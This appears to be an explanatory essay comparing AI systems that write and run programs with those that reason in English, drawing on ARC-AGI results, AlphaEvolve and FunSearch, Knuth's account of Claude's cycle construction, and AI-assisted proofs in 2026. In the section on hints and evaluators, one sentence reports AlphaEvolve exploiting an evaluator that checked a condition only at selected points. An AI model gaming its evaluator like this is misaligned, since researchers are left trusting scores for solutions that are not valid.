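### Writing a program and predicting the grid

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) compared models that wrote a program for the rule (induction) with models that predicted the output grid directly (transduction). The two groups had the same design but solved different puzzles, so what a model had to write affected which puzzles it could solve, at least among the models of 2024. The direct predictors didn't write a rule in any language, so this result doesn't show how Python compares with English.

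A likely reason is that some rules are easy to program and others are easier to recognize than to define. Counting cells takes one line of Python, while deciding which cells belong to the same partly hidden shape can take dozens of lines. The study of Bongard puzzles found a similar division between exact calculation and high-level concepts.

More recent work also found that the two approaches complement each other. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a program search without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That neural system scored 24% when it won, according to ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests,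 though the two scores may come from different puzzles.

### Thousands of programs per puzzle

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and chose among them by running them on that puzzle's examples. The prompts included worked examples with careful step-by-step reasoning, and the model also revised some of its programs. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* reports a score of 50% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize lists Greenblatt's score as 43%, with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

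Generating thousands of programs is useful because each one can be run on the puzzle's examples. If a model writes a correct program once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one correct program in 8,000 is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.97%. Running the programs then identifies the correct one, provided that no wrong program also passes the examples. With 8,000 direct predictions at the same success rate, the right grid would appear about eight times, and a majority vote would select it only if no wrong grid appeared more often. Testing can therefore turn a high pass@k into a high score on a single submitted answer.

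Berman's first system searched more selectively. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024) describes how the system ran Python functions on the examples and used the best functions to build prompts for a new generation of them. It scored 53.6% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had not published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the functions, scored 14% on its own, according to ARC Prize. This large gain with an unchanged model combines the effects of writing code, running it and making hundreds of attempts.

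Successful programs can also serve as training data. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* summarizes a method called SOAR, which samples programs, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. SOAR also trains on programs that pass the test puzzles' examples, which requires no access to the hidden answers. A group of open models trained this way scored above 55% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

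### Berman's switch from Python to English

Berman wrote that Python functions have the advantages of always returning the same output for the same input and being easy to test. But in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), Berman argued that the approach "hits a wall" with ARC-AGI-2. Many of its rules depend on context and recognizing patterns, and programs for them become long and break easily.

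The new system has Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, write 30 sets of English instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of Grok-4 apply each set to the example inputs, and the system scores each set by how many examples or cells it gets right. If no set is perfect, the model revises each of the best five after seeing where that set's output differs from the correct grid. If no revised set is perfect either, the model reads five of the best sets together and writes five new ones, for a maximum of 40 sets per puzzle.

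This system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per puzzle. It scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous record was 25%. According to Berman, the best score for a model on its own was 16%.

The rise from 53.6% to 79.6% can't be credited to English, because Berman had also replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a much stronger model. A better comparison is a Python system from the same month, which built on Berman's 2024 design. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, lists its score as 77.1% and indicates that it used Grok-4 too. (Kellogg later wrote that Berman had used models from several companies, but Berman's own account names only Grok-4.)

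| Entry | Model | Language of the rules | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | GPT-4o | Python | 43% |
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Python | 53.6% |
| Efficient Evolutionary Program Synthesis, 2025 | Apparently Grok-4 | Python | 77.1% |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok-4 | English | 79.6% |

The score rose by 23.5 points from Berman's 2024 entry to the 2025 entry that also used Python. The 2025 entry that used English scored 2.5 points higher still. On a set of 100 puzzles, that would be two or three puzzles, too few to show that English is better. The 2025 systems also differed in their search methods and cost. Most of the gain therefore probably came from stronger models, though English may have helped more on ARC-AGI-2, the version that prompted Berman to switch to it.

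A stronger model may also have made English rules usable. Trelis writes that they were "not possible with models weaker than Grok 4". This is plausible because the model must apply a rule correctly to every grid. If it applies a correct English rule to one grid without a mistake with probability a, it gets three examples and one test grid all right with probability a⁴, which is 81% for a = 0.95 but only 6% for a = 0.5. An interpreter running a correct Python program doesn't make such mistakes. Testing English rules also takes much more computation. Checking 40 sets of instructions on three examples requires a model to apply instructions 120 times, whereas an interpreter can run thousands of programs with very little computation.

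Earlier prompting experiments found that notation made almost no difference unless an interpreter ran the code. Berman's result is consistent with this. Grok-4 could apply many rules to a small grid accurately enough, so running code was less useful than it is in a long calculation. English also made some rules easier to state.

English rules also lack the safeguard of running code. Berman describes reasoning models that think for 20 minutes, then confidently call an object symmetrical when it plainly isn't, and can't see the mistake when corrected. A one-line program that compares the object with its mirror image would expose the error, while a second copy of the same model might repeat it.

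### ARC-AGI-2 without an interpreter

By late 2026 the strongest models no longer needed a system like Berman's. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, then the best verified result for a commercial model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid without using tools, so the 2026 scores show that models can solve nearly all of these puzzles without executing code. They don't show which notation works best, because a model can reason before it answers, and that reasoning could include English rules or Python that it cannot run.

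Programs remain common in the yearly ARC Prize contest, where systems must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses a compressed open model with 176 billion parameters. Several agents each write and test programs for a puzzle, then another step inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. The system scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices together, so we can't tell from the score how much running the programs added. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the contest's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles.

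### What the adapted setup changed in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the example grids with small games. The solver receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the solver takes compared with people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and, according to Faisal, 70.3% with the standard one.

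The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model chooses notes to carry forward as it plays. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

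The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the setup replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. With these two changes, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the same effect for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. With its reasoning setting at "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% without it. Remembering earlier work therefore mattered far more than the reasoning setting.

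The adapted setup probably did not include code execution. ARC Prize defines the adapter by its memory features. ARC Prize's policy is to leave code execution off by default and declare any exception in the model's configuration file. But ARC Prize does not explicitly state in the policy or the results table whether GPT-6.2 could run code when it scored 100%.

In a separate test, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, using a setup called PRO-LONG. For one maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize gives no score for this test, so we can't tell how much the code helped. The model already scores 99.9% with the adapter, which leaves almost no room to improve.

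Weaker models have more room to improve. Frieder's agents, which used files to store confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. But the files gave them a memory as well as programs, and memory also raised GPT-6 Astra's score without any sign of code execution.

GPT-6 Astra often wrote its notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, rather than in English or Python. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to colored mechanisms. These lines were not run as code, but they fit a plan into very little text, which is useful when a model can keep only its notes. ARC Prize saw similar shorthand from other models but did not test whether the same notes would have worked as well in plain English.

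## Case records: constructions and algorithms found by running programs

ARC puzzles have known answers, and their rules only have to work on a few small grids. Models have also found constructions and algorithms that nobody knew, often by writing and running programs. None of these cases includes a comparison run in which the same model had the same problem and the same time but couldn't run code, so they can't show that English reasoning would have failed. But some of the records are detailed enough to show which steps came from a program's output and which came from thinking about that output.

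### Claude's Cycles

The fullest record is *Claude's Cycles* (2026), by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took about an hour to solve half of a problem that Knuth had met while writing a volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*.

The problem concerns m³ points, each with three coordinates i, j and k that run from 0 to m − 1. Three arcs, or one-way connections, leave each point, and each adds 1 to a different coordinate, with m − 1 wrapping round to 0. The task is to find a rule, valid for every m above 2, that splits all 3m³ arcs into three cycles, each passing through every point exactly once. Knuth had solved m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for each m from 4 to 16. Solutions therefore very likely existed for every m above 2, but nobody had a general rule for constructing them. Stappers gave Claude the problem in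 Knuth's wording and told it to record each exploration in a file before starting the next.

Claude first restated the problem. The three cycles must leave each point by different arcs, so a solution gives each point one of the six orderings of the three directions. Claude tested linear formulas for the ordering and some quadratic ones, and none worked. In the second exploration, it tried to search through the assignments for m = 3, but there are 6²⁷ of them, about 10²¹, and the search was far too slow. In the next three explorations, it used a zigzag path that visits every point of a square grid. Extending the path to three dimensions gave one good cycle, but Claude couldn't split the leftover arcs into two more.

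The useful reformulation, at exploration 15, grouped the points into layers by s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arc adds 1 to one coordinate, so it leads from layer s to layer s + 1. A cycle therefore returns to the same layer every m steps, and to show that it visits all m³ points, it is enough to follow it through the m² points of one layer.

At exploration 18, a program that searched in this layered form found a solution for m = 3 in 0.1 seconds, after 10,932 search steps. Claude then found more examples with simulated annealing (SA), a random search that accepts some changes for the worse early on, but saw no rule in them. After exploration 25 Claude wrote, "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math."

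Claude nearly succeeded at exploration 27, when it took the three-dimensional zigzag as one cycle and rotated its coordinates to get the other two. Each cycle on its own visited every point for every m from 3 to 9, but the cycles clashed at 3(m − 1) points, which for m = 9 is 24 out of 729. At exploration 29, Claude showed that no repair of that kind could work. It then went back to an example that annealing had produced at exploration 20 and noticed that, within each layer, the choice of direction depended on only one coordinate. At exploration 31, Claude turned this observation into a Python program, which gave correct cycles for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

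### The rule, and its first steps for m = 3

Knuth simplified the Python program and rewrote it in C. At each point the program works out s, looks up which coordinate to raise, and moves on. This is the whole rule:

| Layer | Condition | First cycle raises | Second cycle raises | Third cycle raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | any other j | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
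| s = m − 1 | any other i | j | k | i |
| all other layers | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| all other layers | any other i | j | i | k |

Each row contains i, j and k once, so no two cycles share an arc. The remaining step is to show that each cycle visits every point.

With m = 3, the first cycle starts at 000. That point is in layer 0 and its j isn't 2, so k goes up, giving 001. In layer 1 j goes up, giving 011. That point is in layer 2 with i = 0, so k goes up, giving 012. The coordinates now add up to 3, which puts the cycle back in layer 0, and k wraps round from 2 to give 010. The next two steps lead to 020 and 021. That last point is in layer 0 with j = 2, so i goes up, giving 121. The cycle has now visited seven of the nine points with i = 0, and it visits the other two, 022 and 002, just before it returns to 000.

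Stappers ran the Python program for every odd m from 3 to 101 and found no failures, but the test did not cover larger values. Knuth wrote the proof. In the first cycle, i changes only in layer 0 when j = m − 1, so the cycle covers all m² points with one value of i before it moves to the next. While i is 0, k has risen by 2 each time the cycle returns to layer 0. Adding 2 repeatedly, modulo m, reaches every value when m is odd but only half of them when m is even, so the argument works only for odd m. Kim Morrison, of the Lean community, had posted a Lean version of the proof by 4 March, four days after the date on Knuth's first draft.

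### What the programs did in that hour

The programs ruled out bad formulas within minutes, produced examples, found the exact points where the near miss failed, and confirmed the final rule. Through reasoning about the problem, Claude came up with the layers, decided to stop relying on annealing, and noticed that one coordinate was enough. The contributions of the programs and the reasoning can't be fully separated, because the observation about the coordinate was about an example that a search had found.

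Knuth's later analysis suggests that the observation mattered because the hard part was knowing what form of rule to look for. There are exactly 4,554 solutions for m = 3, and 760 of them, about one in six, extend to every odd m by a rule that depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m − 1 or something else. Someone who knew to look for a rule of that form could have had a program try the small solutions in turn and would soon have found one. Knuth says the same of a simpler rule, number 369 on the list of 760, that Maximilian Reitbauer found a few days later.

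Claude may not have needed to execute code. Checking the rule for m from 3 to 11 takes 7,665 steps, which a careful model could write out in text, and Knuth had solved m = 3 before Claude started. Stappers's larger test took about 40 million steps, which would be some 400 million tokens at ten tokens a step, but Knuth's proof makes that test unnecessary. So this problem doesn't seem to be out of reach for English reasoning. Running code made each idea quick to test, which let Claude get through 31 explorations in an hour.

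Claude also had help from Stappers, who restarted it several times after errors and had to remind it to document its progress after every two or three programs. The restarts lost some of its earlier results. In *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper*, the blogger vaibhawvipul describes Claude as "a very fast, creative collaborator that needs hand-holding".

Among even values of m, Claude had solved 4, 6 and 8 but had found no general rule. When Stappers asked it to continue, it eventually could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. It spent much of a second attempt, which lasted about four hours, speeding up its search instead of looking for a construction. Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, then used GPT-5.3-Codex to produce a single program covering every even m from 8 up, and tested it on all even values up to 200 and some as large as 2,000. Ho thought this more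 complicated pattern would be much messier to prove correct by hand, but GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof that Ho did not have to edit. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with both GPT and Claude, found a simpler construction soon afterwards.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Claude chose its own next step in each exploration, whereas other systems fix the procedure in advance and use a language model only to rewrite programs. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, was an early success of this type. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), FunSearch keeps several populations of programs, runs each program and scores the result. It then puts some of the programs, sorted by score, into a new prompt and has the model write another. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can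 choose in a many-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie in a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, works on whole files of code instead of a single short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that begins with a program and an evaluator, both supplied by the user. The evaluator is code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model proposes an edit, the evaluator runs the edited program, and AlphaEvolve adds that program and its score to the database. FunSearch needed millions of samples from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands and improves with better models.

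*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why one might search among programs when the goal is a graph or a set of points. Its example is a 50-point graph with as many edges as possible and no cycles of three or four edges. An ordinary search adds and removes edges one at a time, and easily gets stuck at a messy graph that no small change improves. The best graph is highly regular and has a short program, whereas most of the messy ones probably don't, so searching among short programs favours regular objects. This is an argument for writing candidates as programs, although short English descriptions would favour the same objects. The practical difference is that a computer can build the graph from the program and count its edges.

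In most of their work, however, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that were themselves search methods, each with a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to the language model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates, so the advantage here comes from running the program.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

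The saving grows with size because the same method applies to blocks within blocks. A matrix with 1,024 rows divides into fours five times over, so the new method uses (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications that Strassen's does. (Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for single 4 × 4 matrices, but they don't work on blocks in this way.)

A method of this type corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimizer, which begins with random numbers and adjusts them until the sum is close to the array. Over 15 successive edits, the models added random noise to help the optimizer explore, added a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number, and changed how the optimizer starts and how large its steps are. The evaluator ran each version from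 many random starting points, rounded the results to whole and half numbers to make the method exact, and recorded the fewest terms found.

An engineer could have suggested any of these edits in conversation, and the models labelled several of them with English comments such as "Add noise to the decomposition parameters". But nobody could have known from the descriptions which combination would reach 48. Finding out required running the optimizer repeatedly.

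The same division is easy to see in a rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres. When a job needs a machine, the rule gives each available machine the score

−(c + r + r/c + c/r),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take and r is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms cost least when c and r are equal, so the rule prefers machines that won't run out of one resource while the other sits idle. Anybody could write this formula down. AlphaEvolve selected it by running candidates on a simulator of past workloads, and in use it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

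### Results since then, and the help behind them

In the first tests, on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. One improvement was to the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. Georgiev and colleagues extended the tests to 67 problems and also reported the failures, which few records of this kind do. They found AlphaEvolve good at constructions that current mathematics could already reach, given enough time to find the right mix of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The constructions it finds also don't prove that no better ones exist.

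Work on one of the 67 problems combined AlphaEvolve with reasoning in prose and in Lean. The problem concerns Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds small Kakeya sets in three dimensions, Gemini Deep Think wrote a prose proof of a formula for their size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it themselves.

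A short hint in English could matter as much as the search. For a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve without hints found sets of size q² − O(q log q), where q is the number of positions along each side. Given only the hint that q² − q^(3/2) was possible, up to a smaller error term, it soon got close to that size and eventually reached it. Experts got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A badly chosen evaluator can reward invalid solutions, and Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve exploiting one that checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere.

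By 2026 the approach was cheap and widely available. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, updated that month). The open system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) broke ten records for $28 on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings. It used a single Python script that kept only the best program so far and prompted a model to improve it.

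### The comparison that nobody ran

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. When the model always received the original program instead of the best ones so far, the results were clearly worse for both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Georgiev and colleagues report "much better results" from evolving search methods than from looking for the construction directly. But in both experiments, the weaker version also wrote programs and had a machine run and score them.

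Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether the evolution is necessary. They gave three methods a budget of $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. The second sampled programs independently from a model and kept the best, and the third showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method that reused earlier programs did so on six.

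How people posed the problem mattered more than the search. On an inequality from Fourier analysis where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

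These results suggest that elaborate methods for evolving programs matter less than having a machine run and score many attempts at a well-posed problem. They don't show how much running the programs adds, because all the methods did it. Measuring that would require a comparison in which the model writes the answer itself, such as a list of circle positions, and the same evaluator scores it under the same budget. Results on the kissing number problem give a hint of what might happen, because Gideoni and colleagues note that models often list the spheres' positions directly there and don't build on known arrangements. Their simple methods reached only 438 spheres, against AlphaEvolve's 593. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, and ShinkaEvolve, which does evolve its programs, reached only 402.

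### The Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

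The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that no two points close together have the same image. The conjecture held that the whole map must then be reversible. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. With x, y and z for the coordinates, it sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

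(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this in a few minutes. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Lean checks appeared the same day, and Ramos and colleagues verified the map in Isabelle, another proof checker.

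A brute-force search for the map would almost certainly fail, because there are far more conditions than unknowns. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them have 360. Their determinant can have degree 18 and therefore 1,330 coefficients, of which all but one must be zero. That makes 1,329 conditions (Tao's post gives 1,299, a small slip).

Mathematicians have since found a reason why the map exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. This is why three points share an image. Requiring the linear and quadratic polynomials to have no common factor, in a suitably normalized way, makes the multiplication reversible nearby. Surprisingly, a well-chosen slice of the space of such pairs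 has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space.

A person could follow that route with pen and paper, but nobody has shown that Fable took it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation with its answer. They could explain which terms appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients. Fable may have found the map by reasoning in prose, by using a computer algebra program, or by doing both. The published accounts establish that computers checked the answer, but this is not evidence that Fable needed a computer to find it.

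### Elliptic curves of record rank

There is no such doubt about the computing in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians look for its rational points, where x and y are both fractions. One rational point on this curve is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at a known point crosses the curve again at another rational point, and reflecting that one gives (129/100, −383/1000). Every rational point on this curve can be reached from (3, 5) by steps like these, so its rank is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and each higher rank needs one more. Nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high the rank can be.

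| Rank at least | Found | By |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| 29 | 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 and 31 | August 2026 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

The answers are easy to check. Andrej Dujella's record page, *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), gives the curve's equation and 32 points. A computer can confirm by exact arithmetic that the points lie on the curve, and a further calculation shows that they are independent.

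Finding such a curve takes far more computation. Li estimates in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the AI-assisted searchers have examined about 10¹⁹ curves. By mid-November 2026 they had found three of rank at least 32. A model reasoning in English couldn't carry out this search within any realistic token budget, even at one token per curve, although a shorter route to such a curve might exist. Mathematicians relied on computers for this search long before language models existed, so the reason to use code here isn't specific to models.

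All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface to produce candidates. Li has since found several other surfaces that also work. Dujella calls AI "a real participant in the search" but points out that a human built the geometric object behind the records two decades ago. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt. Both know the field well, and it is unclear how much of the method Claude chose itself.

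The research group Epoch AI had listed rank 30 among its open problems for AI. In *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, it hoped that any AI solution would come from a useful new idea. Lewis Combes, a member of the University of Sydney team that found one of the rank-32 curves, half-expected someone to announce new records every week after August to advertise an unpublished method. They didn't come, and Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has such a method.

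## Case records: research-level proofs and the part Lean played in them

A computer can check a record elliptic curve using a short list of points, but a general theorem has no such test, because an error anywhere in the argument can invalidate the proof. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous conjectures, usually with a machine-checked proof among the published files. The files don't show whether a model found the argument by writing Lean, used Lean to test steps during the search, or translated a proof it already had in English.

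| Result | 2026 | Lean's part, as far as the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproved) | May | No Lean version at first |
| Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force | September | Translation after the search |
| Unique Games Conjecture | October | Lean version released with the paper, order unclear |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | October | Computer-checked, order unclear |
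| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | November | The only complete public proof, order partly clear |

### Navier–Stokes: 88 hours of search, then 17 hours of Lean

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

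According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version. The search for the proof used an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

The Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) credits Lean with a major role in this project. In OpenAI's timeline, that role began after the agents had their proof. The agents could run code, so some may have tried out lemmas in Lean before then, but OpenAI doesn't mention this.

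Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that formalizing the 166-page paper by hand would take 132,800 hours. The estimate uses an old rule of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that research is 20 times harder. Comparing it with the 17 hours the formalization took exaggerates the saving, because those 17 hours are elapsed time. If a thousand agents shared the work, they put in 17,000 hours in total. Even so, a developer can now add a Lean version to a long proof in less than a day, so a Lean version is weak evidence that Lean helped to find the proof.

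A rival project used Lean at a different point. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, proved on 15 August that the Euler equations, which leave out friction, can also break down under a smooth force. Scientific American reports that they verified the proof in Lean. Tao (2026) wrote on 8 September that the pair had spent weeks making the partly AI-written text acceptable and had to release it early. They therefore had a machine-checked theorem before they had a finished paper. It is less clear whether they discovered the proof before starting the Lean work.

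In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows rigorously that an exact one lies nearby. Part of the argument therefore came from running programs. The proof also has a Lean formalization.

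### Unique Games, Yang–Mills and hundreds more

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, with papers and some Lean proofs. The best known is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. The next day, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently nobody had understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the English paper unclear and compared it to something written on psychedelics.

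It is unclear here whether the English proof or the Lean version was written first. The paper's file name includes the date 23 September, which left 13 days to add a Lean version, but the date doesn't show when that version was written.

Across the whole release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results and none for the other 58%, about 216 results. If the model normally found its proofs by writing them in Lean, we would expect a complete Lean proof for nearly every result. The model may still have used Lean for part of the search.

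These results also needed far less coordination than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reported that one agent with one prompt produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate between 1 and 20 million tokens per result, too few for another group of 10,000 agents. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

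Later in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (2026) that it didn't properly credit the human work behind it. The computer check and the committee's review both concern the finished proof, so they don't establish whether a proof checker was used during the search.

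### The generalized Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by little more than √n. The generalized version gives a similar bound for primes that leave a chosen remainder when divided by a given number, such as those ending in 7. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of both, made with Claude. It consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no English paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

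The leading ideas behind this claimed proof seem to have come in ordinary mathematical language rather than in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Alpöge began with an idea from a simpler setting and looked for the right analogy, and Claude then took over much of the technical development. The steps Alpöge dates, from 6 October onward, are mathematical ideas rather than Lean files. Claude may still have worked out many of the details directly in Lean, and it is unclear how many agents took part.

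The proof could also be written in prose, but Torres reports Alpöge as saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At an hour a page, one reader working 2,000 hours a year would need 125 years to read them. A single undetected error could invalidate the result, so a prose version alone would have left everyone unsure whether the hypothesis was proved, a question that Lean settled within a day.

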